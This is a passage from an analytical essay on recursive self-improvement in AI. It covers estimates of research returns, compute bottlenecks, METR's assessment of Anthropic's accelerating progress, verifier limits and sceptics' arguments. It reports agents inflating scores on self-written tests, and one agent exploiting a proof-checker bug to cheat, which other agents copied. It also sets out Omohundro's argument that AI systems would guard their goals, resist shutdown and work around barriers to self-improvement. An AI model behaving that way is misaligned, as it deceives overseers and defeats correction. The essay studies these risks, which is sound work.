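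These estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for the third subfield is the widest, at 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1. Tadepalli also lists a 2024 estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

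Both of Ho and Whitfill's measures are imperfect. One uses training costs, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how much a trained system costs to run, and Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether r is similar for both kinds of cost. The other counts authors, which can mislead because a narrow count misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, while a broad one includes people who contributed little.

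The estimates may be too high because companies were adding computing power throughout the period. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware, and some ideas work well only at scale. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, brings only small gains unless there is plenty of computing power. In a software-only explosion the hardware stays fixed, so r would be lower than the historical estimates.

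There are also reasons to think r could be higher. Most estimates leave out better tools for the model and improvements made after its initial training. They also treat a smarter system as equivalent to more researchers, so they miss part of the gain if a brilliant researcher can do things that no number of mediocre ones can. Overall, it is reasonable to guess that r is above 1 for language models, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

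Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if the central estimates held. Averaging across the three subfields gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. They start from a doubling every 4.5 months, an outside estimate of the current pace of progress from software alone. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, so after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today. This would require r to hold steady while software became roughly 360 times as good.

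This calculation depends on the gap between a and b as well as on their ratio. An a of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas Ord and Tadepalli both use models in which a cannot exceed 1. If a were 1 and r stayed the same, the 17 months would become about 23. The r = 1.5 case in the table also has a high a, and with a at 1 its endless doublings would take 58 months. The acceleration would be slower but still drastic, so r remains the more important uncertainty.

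All of this applies only once AI has taken over all AI research. The AI workforce could be enormous by then. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, each day. An AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher a day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Their range is 2 million to 200 million. They assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's, and they don't count the computing power these researchers would need for their experiments.

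### Computing power and human work as brakes

AI systems that do research need computers both to run on and to test their ideas, but the simple formula counts only the first use. The second may be much larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

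Whether this would stop the loop depends on how large the experiments have to be. If a company can learn what it needs from experiments of a fixed size, better software lets each one run with less computing power, so a growing AI workforce can run more of them.

Suppose instead that an experiment is informative only if it is 1% of the size of the next leading model. As software improves, the company trains a more ambitious model on the same hardware, and the experiments grow with it. Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the final training run by the same factor, so the company can run no more experiments than before, however many AI researchers it has.

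In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use companies' responses to changes in the relative price of computing power and researchers to estimate how easily one can replace the other. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the leading models. So the conclusion drawn from r could reverse even if r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on substitution inconclusive.

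Nobody knows yet which case is closer to reality. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and automated researchers may find better ways to do it. Some ideas need no experiments at all. But a small test could easily miss the value of something like the transformer, whose advantages appear only at scale.

Tasks that are hard to automate also limit acceleration. If a tenth of the time on a project goes to work that only people can do, the project can go only ten times as fast, even if AI finishes everything else instantly. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the parts of an activity that don't become more productive hold back the whole. A company can keep accelerating only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking.

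Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation causes explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. That model includes progress in hardware, so it doesn't show that software progress alone could have this effect. There is also little evidence about which tasks will resist automation longest, or how much they will slow the rest. Obtaining data and other time-consuming steps may also slow the loop.

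### Two ways of measuring the loop

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that the standard formula treats quantity as a substitute for quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore splits AI progress into *capability* and *efficiency*. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power, which includes doing the same task better.

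In this model, efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks faster, but progress still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing time. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and a software-driven explosion requires both values to be above 1. AI doesn't have to automate research completely, as long as the share left to humans shrinks fast enough.

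Tadepalli compares the growth of AI efficiency with the growth of research staff. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient, and leading companies have employed about 2.4 times as many researchers. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of these growth rates is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. A ratio of 1.07 means that doubling all the research done so far has made AI slightly more than twice as efficient, which is barely enough for improvement to speed itself up.

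The estimate for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. It comes from METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Judging by the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do.

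I would trust this number less than its size suggests if it were not for the wide interval.

It assumes that the length of a task decides whether AI can do it, and that METR's tasks resemble AI research. Choosing what to study next may take a researcher only an afternoon, yet in Anthropic's tests Claude rarely improved on researchers' good choices.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Capability alone was enough in another 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too noisy and come from the past. The model also leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could make an explosion harder.

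The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of the simulations. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now and look for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more people or computing power. Full automation does not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

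Cunningham and colleagues measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year. By their figures, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Using the gains that engineers report, they estimate that each point has added only about 9% since coding agents arrived. At that rate, 7 points would not quite double research effort, short of the tripling required.

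The 9% figure is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. They also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every part of AI development is counted. In their formula, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold growth a year for the initial training of the largest models, would raise the threshold to about 18%, twice the current figure.

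The two papers' headline results conflict less than they appear to, because they answer different questions. Tadepalli asks whether recent trends would eventually lead to an explosion, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps researchers enough to cause one. A feedback loop that is too weak now could become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks. Both papers put the return to research close to 1, and both answers depend heavily on how fast software efficiency is growing. Published estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of ten.

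Cunningham and colleagues also say an acceleration could be real but temporary, and they call such episodes "growth spurts". AI may help most with the parts of research that are easy to check, such as making code run faster. If a piece of code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and progress then depends on parts of the work where AI helps less. An acceleration could also be narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other valuable work.

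Money could strengthen the loop, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more computers and data. This process is slower than improving software, but it could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not.

### The pace at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, provides rare evidence on whether progress inside a leading company has sped up. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held around 15 interviews with key staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

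METR is more cautious overall. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

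Anthropic's own published estimates were lower. The document accompanying its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends partly on models that outsiders can't test.

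METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff said that AI mostly assists people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because making employees faster does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

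Kwa (2026) tried to get a firmer figure from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day. Using standard economic assumptions, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. His result holds only if the new code is as good and concise as the old, which is a big assumption when AI writes most of it. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

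METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in the result. Outsiders can't judge the result because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The Associated Press also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

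Anthropic invited the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might benefit from appearing to make fast progress. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

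Even if the pace of progress has doubled, improvement may not be speeding itself up. If AI assistants made research twice as productive and then stopped getting more useful, progress would settle at a new, faster rate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a "recursive reproduction number" to distinguish self-amplification from speed. When the number is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and when it is below 1, the effect fades. A company can make rapid progress with a number below 1 by spending heavily, or have a number above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The number can also be above 1 for the industry but below 1 at every company, if companies learn enough from one another's advances.

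Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That assumes each new gain will keep adding as much speed as the last, which is uncertain. To test this assumption, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. On the day METR's report came out, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised that the company would share its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat. That analysis will help outsiders judge how strong the feedback loop is only if it includes some of what Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

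## What limits self-improvement

The formula for returns to research effort describes how quickly a self-improvement loop speeds up or slows down, but not what would finally stop it. Writers on AI have proposed many limits. Some would cap a system's ability, some would cap only its speed, and others would make it depend on outside data, laboratories or human judgement. A limit of this last kind can become a limit on ability, since some discoveries may become impossible for a system if people cut it off from the laboratory it depends on.

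### What a verifier can recognise

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Filling in a hard sudoku may take an hour, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. Self-improvement relies on this gap. A model can propose a hundred changes, most of them bad, and still improve as long as a verifier can pick out the few good ones.

The verifier also limits the loop, because a system can select only the improvements that its verifier can detect. Suppose a coding agent finds a way to write code that is easier to maintain. If the verifier only runs tests, this change scores no better than a useless one, and the loop may drop it.

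This helps explain why AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and code. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) points out that automatic checks in these fields are fast, cheap to run and decisive. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a proof checker accepts a proof or rejects it. Developers can train models directly on the results, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct one. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio credits this method with many recent gains in coding and mathematics. He accepts that the gains are real, but doubts that they show progress in the parts of research that no program can grade.

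Cao and Yang distinguish two reasons why checking can be hard. Everyone knows what success would look like for a new drug, but finding out whether it works takes years, which limits speed. With a new concept, people may not yet know what it is good for. Entropy's value became clear through later theories and technologies, not through its score on an existing test, so a loop with a fixed verifier would have had no basis for keeping it.

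They propose two conditions for a useful new concept. It must shorten the solutions to a family of tasks by more than the length of its own definition, and it must make some previously unsolvable tasks solvable with the same amount of searching. For example, a 50-symbol definition that cuts each of ten solutions from 100 symbols to 80 reduces the total from 1,000 to 850, including the definition. The formulas for the two conditions aren't quite compatible, though, because they treat an unsolved task as having an infinitely long solution. If the family includes such a task, the old total is infinite, so any concept that makes the whole family solvable counts as a saving, however long its definition is.

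That flaw is probably repairable, but *Beyond Fixed Representations* is a proposal and doesn't prove that AI can't invent concepts. Cao and Yang ask whether a model that had never seen any mathematics could invent the idea of number after looking at five apples, seven chairs and three people. They answer that no current system could, but they report no test. They also mention a partial counterexample, DreamCoder, which solves programming tasks, turns recurring pieces of code into new functions, and uses those functions on later tasks. DreamCoder works in a formal language on tasks that people chose and can score, so it shows that a machine can invent useful concepts when it has a good verifier.

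Chien-Ping Lu (2026) proves a narrower claim in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*. Lu distinguishes how easily a system finds solutions from its *frontier*, the set of tasks for which the rules allow it an acceptable solution. If an update makes the checker no more permissive and gives the system nothing that the old rules would have forbidden, then every task the new version can do was already inside the old frontier. Lu acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful for testing claims that an update has pushed a system past its old frontier, because anyone who makes such a claim should be able to identify the rule that changed.

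Lu illustrates this with an agent that repairs tiny programs made of AND, OR and XOR operations. When the agent could change all seven operations in an eight-input program, it could produce 2,187 different functions. Finding the right one took 1,094 checks on average when the agent tried candidates blindly, but only about 10 when it used each failed check to rule out other candidates. The better search did not expand the set of functions it could produce. When the agent could change only the four operations nearest the inputs, it could produce 81 functions, however well it searched.

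This experiment used no neural network, and the checker tried every possible input, which is impractical for most real software. Lu also does not claim that the pace of practical improvement is limited. A frontier can be enormous. For example, a proof checker accepts any valid proof small enough for it to process, so a system whose work only had to pass a proof checker could keep getting better at mathematics for a very long time.

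Many verifiers are much less reliable than a proof checker. If a verifier is right at least two-thirds of the time on every case, and its errors are independent, then by Lu's formula a majority vote of 83 runs is wrong less than 1% of the time. But 83 runs of the same AI judge are not independent, and the judge may make the same mistake in all of them.

The best reply to the verifier limit is that a system could improve its verifier too, since a better model may write better tests. But *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can raise its scores on its own tests while its performance on a hidden evaluation falls. The tests may have become easier, or they may share the mistaken assumption behind the agent's work. The paper traces the problem to the loss of an outside standard, so agents could still write tests if something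 else decided what to accept.

According to *VeriFine* (2026), a paper on AI that reasons about the physical world, self-improvement stalls when the verifier nears its limit, but a small amount of well-chosen human guidance can recalibrate the verifier. That might be enough for the system to keep improving, though it would depend on people.

People can give that guidance only while they can judge the work. *From AGI to ASI* calls the lack of good tests above the human level the "evaluation problem". AI systems could set problems for one another. Developers could also measure progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, but discoveries are too infrequent to give much feedback. Nobody knows how to build a practical test of general superhuman ability. Formal checkers can also have bugs. In a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, one of a group of agents working on hard mathematical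 conjectures found that a bug in the proof checker let it substitute a trivial problem. Other agents copied it, although some reported the cheating and eventually organised a boycott.

### Learning from its own output

A model can also train on text it wrote. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade, so AI companies have a strong reason to try this.

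Training models on the unfiltered output of earlier models tends to make them worse. Suppose one in every thousand sentences in the training text uses a certain rare expression, and each new model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences contains the expression. If so, neither the next model nor any later one will learn it. As more rare material disappears this way, the models gradually lose variety. Each model also picks up the previous model's mistakes. *From AGI to ASI* points to evidence that performance levels off under this kind of training and can even degenerate.

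Keeping fresh human text in the training data helps restore what a model has lost, because rare expressions have a chance to return in every round. Filtering the model's own output can also help. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem one time in ten. If a checker removes the wrong answers, a model that trains on the rest may succeed more often. But filtering can't bring back anything the model has stopped producing, so a system may need both fresh data and filtering.

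The strongest evidence that a closed loop can work comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested promising moves, a search looked ahead to find better ones, and the network then trained on the results. AlphaZero used no human games, and its play didn't degenerate. But the rules of chess determine who has won and describe everything that can happen in the game, and nobody has comparably complete rules for biology.

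Language models could copy part of this method. *From AGI to ASI* suggests letting a model spend extra computation on improving its answers, then training the next model on the improved versions. Conversations with millions of users could add new training material, as could simulations where good ones exist. A lack of human text may therefore slow progress without stopping it. But these two sources still depend on things outside the system, namely the users and the world that a simulation has to match.

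### Waiting for experiments

Many inventions have to be tested in the physical world, and even a clever inventor has to wait for the result. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer calculates how much intelligence can speed up this kind of research. In drug development, making a new molecule takes days or weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years.

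In his model, a researcher chooses from a pool of untested hypotheses, of which a share q is productive. Selection skill, s, is the probability that the researcher identifies the best one. The rest of the time, the researcher picks at random and still has a chance q of success. The total chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore s + (1 − s)q. Dividing one researcher's chance by another's gives the speed-up:

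*speed-up = (s₁ + (1 − s₁)q) / (s₂ + (1 − s₂)q)*

In a field where a tenth of hypotheses are productive, a perfect chooser (s₁ = 1) always succeeds, while an ordinary one (s₂ = 0.1) succeeds 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the time. The perfect chooser is therefore 1/0.19, or about 5.3, times as fast. If only 1% of hypotheses are productive, random picks help the ordinary chooser less, and the speed-up rises to 9.2. The speed-up can never exceed s₁/s₂, which is 10 in this case.

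That ceiling depends entirely on the ordinary chooser's skill. If s₂ were 0.01, the ceiling would be 100, and compared with someone who chooses at random there would be no ceiling. If one experiment in five already succeeds, perfect choices can make research at most five times as fast. Intelligence can help much more in fields where people nearly always fail. Luuk also assumes that an ordinary researcher spots the best idea 10% of the time, no matter how many bad ideas surround it. That seems too high for drug discovery, where he cites an estimate of about 10³³ drug-like molecules.

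Luuk then simulated this kind of search. In the two scenarios below, nine out of ten hypotheses were certain to fail, and confirming one hypothesis could make others testable. A test took 1 time unit in the digital domain and 100 in the physical one. The table gives the average time each chooser took to make all the gains it could.

| Selection skill | Digital domain | Physical domain |
|---|---|---|
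| Ordinary (0.1) | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Very high (0.9) | 10.5 | 979 |
| Perfect (1) | 9.4 | 902 |

Even the perfect chooser needed 902 time units in the physical domain, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Both times amount to about nine tests, so most of the gap comes from setting physical tests to take 100 times as long. The more informative result is that an ordinary chooser with fast digital tests finished about ten times as quickly as a perfect chooser with slow physical tests.

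Luuk also argues that a big advantage over people need not mean rapid progress. In his easiest scenario, where no hypothesis was certain to fail, the very skilled chooser was only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. Adding three certain duds for every real hypothesis raised that ratio to 7.5, almost entirely because the ordinary chooser slowed down. The skilled one also took slightly longer than before.

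All these results assume that intelligence can't make experiments faster, which Luuk calls the model's strongest assumption. A more intelligent system might, for example, invent a better instrument. Luuk replies that developing the instrument would itself require experiments, but concedes that it could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. This omission could matter a lot. If the perfect chooser spent 300 time units developing an instrument that cut each test from 100 units to 10, nine tests would take 90 units, for a total of 390 instead of 902. The next project could use the same instrument.

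Intelligence might also reduce the number of experiments needed. Each test in the simulation settles one hypothesis, but a well-designed experiment can settle many. If each experiment rules out half of the remaining possibilities, twenty are enough to find one answer among a million. Luuk thinks richer results would add little, because the perfect chooser already wastes almost no tests. But that chooser can only pick from a list of tests that each settle one hypothesis, and a better experimenter could need fewer tests by designing ones that settle several at once.

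Experiments can often run in parallel too. The simulated agents test one hypothesis at a time, even when several are ready. If nine tests could run in three batches of three, they would take 300 time units instead of 900. Running tests in parallel doesn't help when each experiment depends on the previous one, or when researchers have to follow patients for years, as Luuk points out. It also requires more laboratories, staff and permission, which people can withhold.

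Reasoning can sometimes replace an experiment. Luuk objects that a theory becomes knowledge only once somebody confirms it, and cites the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But physicists built on the theory for decades before confirming it. His better example is Archimedes, who couldn't have worked out relativity, however brilliant he was, because he lacked the necessary mathematics and measurements. Modern AI starts with far more of both, but nobody knows how many discoveries can already be made from existing data.

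The need to run experiments slows software research the least. Luuk accepts that tests in purely digital domains can run quickly and in parallel, and much AI research is digital. His argument therefore applies more to the development of new drugs, materials and chips than to an AI system that rewrites its own training code.

People can also slow a digital loop deliberately. When Luuk made ten key steps wait for approval, the very skilled chooser's time rose from 10.5 to 51.5 units, and the ordinary chooser's rose from 90.3 to 146. He concludes that such delays slow intelligent agents disproportionately, which is true in relative terms, but the ordinary chooser lost more time overall, and the skilled one still finished almost three times as fast.

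### Training time and physical limits

The slowest step in improving AI software is often training a new model. If each generation takes three months to train, a company can train only four a year. For the AI to become 1,000 times as good in a year, each generation would have to be about 5.6 times as good as the last. Adding chips doesn't always shorten training by much, because moving data between them can take longer than the calculations. But training time limits only how fast AI improves, and developers can partly avoid the delay by training smaller models or improving the tools around an existing one.

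Physics sets firmer limits. Signals can't travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) thinks the laws of physics probably rule out infinite progress in finite time. But he adds that today's computers are very far from these limits, so self-improvement could transform the world before it stopped.

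Mathematics also limits what any AI can do, however advanced. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish running, and some problems would take far too long to solve exactly. But these limits rarely settle whether a particular invention is possible. An approximate solution is often good enough, and *From AGI to ASI* warns that there may be no general way to know how good an approximation can be without finding it.

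Hutter also asks whether more speed means more intelligence. He quotes Yudkowsky's version of an argument by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, giving infinitely many doublings in four years. Hutter calls this a "speed explosion" because nothing in the argument makes the researchers more intelligent.

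Hutter then imagines a society of minds that run as software. If everything in their world speeds up equally, they won't notice any change. People outside will see the society run faster until they can no longer follow it, and eventually it may look like random noise. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group observes one.

According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh makes the same point as Vinge with the example of a dog, which would never beat a decent human at chess however fast it thought. This is a good objection to treating speed and intelligence as the same thing, but a human-level AI researcher, unlike a dog, can look for ways to make itself more intelligent, and at higher speed it can try more of them each year. Speed can also directly improve a decision, as when a chess program has time to look further ahead.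 The benefit runs out quickly if the program searches blindly, though, and *From AGI to ASI* attributes the big gains to better ways of choosing where to search.

### The sceptics' case

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not given enough evidence for it. He doesn't try to prove that any one of the limits above will stop self-improvement. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its growth will then keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

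Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad compares this to a famous 1960 projection in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations forecast he cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

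Thorstad gives four more reasons for doubt. One is that good ideas become harder to find, because the easiest are found first. US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. He also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, and that growth will run into physical constraints, as chipmakers have found now that transistors are only about ten atoms wide.

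Thorstad's remaining reason is that performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. In chess, weather prediction and protein folding, computing power has grown exponentially, but results have improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

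Thorstad finds the opposing arguments thin. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems, and compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very start of the field, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing computers, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but couldn't have done what Turing did. He also argues that many of Bostrom's scenarios show how AI might improve quickly for a while, but not why it would continue to do so.

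Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable, and the uncertain estimates of r don't fully meet it. Some of his specific arguments are weaker. The growing difficulty of finding ideas is already counted in r, so progress can still speed up if r is above 1. An AI workforce can also grow much faster than a human one. Keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. *From AGI to ASI* points out that a company could multiply its AI researchers by about that much within hours or weeks, by moving computers from other work or installing new ones. Another 18-fold increase would be harder unless the AI had become much more efficient by then.

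The argument from performance depends heavily on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. A steady rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in those odds.

Thorstad challenged his opponents to find a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is a candidate, though it is debatable whether the length of the tasks an AI can complete measures its intelligence. The time horizon doubles every 131 days, or grows about sevenfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, but it also estimates that better hardware, more spending and better algorithms together raise effective computing power about tenfold a year. The time horizon is therefore growing more slowly than effective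 computing power.

Peter Bentley, the professor who called recursive self-improvement "nonsense", told Live Science that the hard part is getting AI to do the research that leads to a more powerful successor without relying on human expertise and physical infrastructure. This is a strong argument against a system improving in isolation. But he goes too far in demanding that a self-improving system test itself "exhaustively" in the real world, since people have improved their own inventions without testing them exhaustively.

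Salvaggio compares a completely closed self-improving system to a microphone that picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker until only noise is left. AI agents are usually copies of the same model, so running more of them doesn't add the variety that he thinks recursion needs. He therefore asks what the "self" in self-improvement includes. If people supply the goals, the new data and the judgement of what counts as better, they are part of the system that is improving.

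As evidence, he cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents could do the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that clearly weren't working and made poor use of feedback. The papers' authors rejected the agents' results.

Two papers are a small sample, and AlphaZero shows that copies of one model can learn from each other without collapsing into noise. Still, in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, people had written a scoring rule, and the agents far outperformed the human researchers. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to work out for themselves what would count as an answer, and they did badly. This contrast fits the idea that automatic checks explain much of AI's recent progress.

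### How high the ceiling might be

Most of these arguments don't establish where a ceiling on self-improvement would be, and it could be far above human ability. What *From AGI to ASI* calls the "abstraction barrier" comes closest to an argument for a ceiling near the human level. On this hypothesis, a model that learns from human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones from raw data. If its training data stopped before Newton, it would probably never arrive at general relativity. An AI with this weakness might think faster and remember more than people without understanding anything they couldn't.

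The example is weaker than it sounds, because no human of that period arrived at relativity either. People developed it after centuries of observation and new mathematics, so a fair test would also give the model instruments and time. Even if the barrier is real, large groups of human-level systems might achieve things that no human organisation could.

A ceiling near the human level is most plausible where only people can verify the results. If a system is rewarded for impressing human judges, its training does little to encourage ideas that they can't appreciate. Even then, people can recognise a good proof, a working engine or a beautiful piece of music that they could never have produced. In chess, where the rules determine the winner, programs surpassed human players long ago. AI could therefore far exceed people in some fields while staying near their level in others.

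Chess also shows that a limit may matter little in practice. *From AGI to ASI* says that provably perfect play would require a search too vast for any computer, but imperfect programs still beat every human. Thorstad may likewise be right that AI will not soon be as far above people as people are above mice, which is roughly the gap Chalmers had in mind. But containment could be difficult long before AI reaches that point, since the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment had only human intelligence and a great deal of time to think.

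## What happens to safeguards as a system changes itself

A system that still has the safeguards its builders gave it needs less strict containment than one that has lost them. These safeguards may be goals, instructions, filters or a trained habit of refusing harmful requests, and a system that changes itself could alter any of them. There are old arguments both for expecting the safeguards to last and for doubting that they will.

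### Why a system might protect its goals

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI system would protect its goals from change unless its designers deliberately counteracted this tendency. He gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture based on that paper. The robot has a strong reason to adopt a faster algorithm, because it would play better in every future game. But if the change also weakens that goal, the robot will do badly for the rest of its existence, judged by its current goal. Omohundro therefore expected such a system to study itself closely before changing anything, and to spell out its goals so that later versions would serve them too.

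Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A system might have a goal that refers to its own stored goals, such as wanting them set to zero. It might delete part of a very long description of its goals to save memory. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal this to its rivals, since a threat is more credible if the system wants to carry it out. He called these cases odd, though the desire for revenge seems less odd if many AI systems have to bargain with one another.

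By Omohundro's argument, a system would protect bad goals as firmly as good ones, so any mistake in the original goals would become harder to correct. He also thought the chess robot in his example would resist being turned off, and that an intelligent system would treat barriers to self-improvement as problems to work around. If he was right, a system's tendency to preserve its goals is itself a reason to contain it.

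It is also unclear how well the argument fits today's AI. Omohundro expected self-improvement to push systems towards acting like rational economic agents with a single, consistent set of preferences, because inconsistency is wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles without ever being better off. But a language model doesn't store its goals in one place where it could guard them. Its habit of refusing harmful requests depends on its weights, and retraining could unintentionally weaken that habit.

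### Trusting a successor

Even an agent that wants to keep its goals needs a way to know that its successor will share them. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty for agents that rely on mathematical proof. It became known as the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose a parent machine acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. Before it can build a faster child with the same axioms and the same rule, it must prove that doing so is safe. The parent can tell from the child's code that the child will act only on proofs of safety. But it can't check the child's actions one by one in advance, because the child is supposed to find things the parent would miss. The parent therefore needs a general principle that any action these axioms prove safe is in fact safe.

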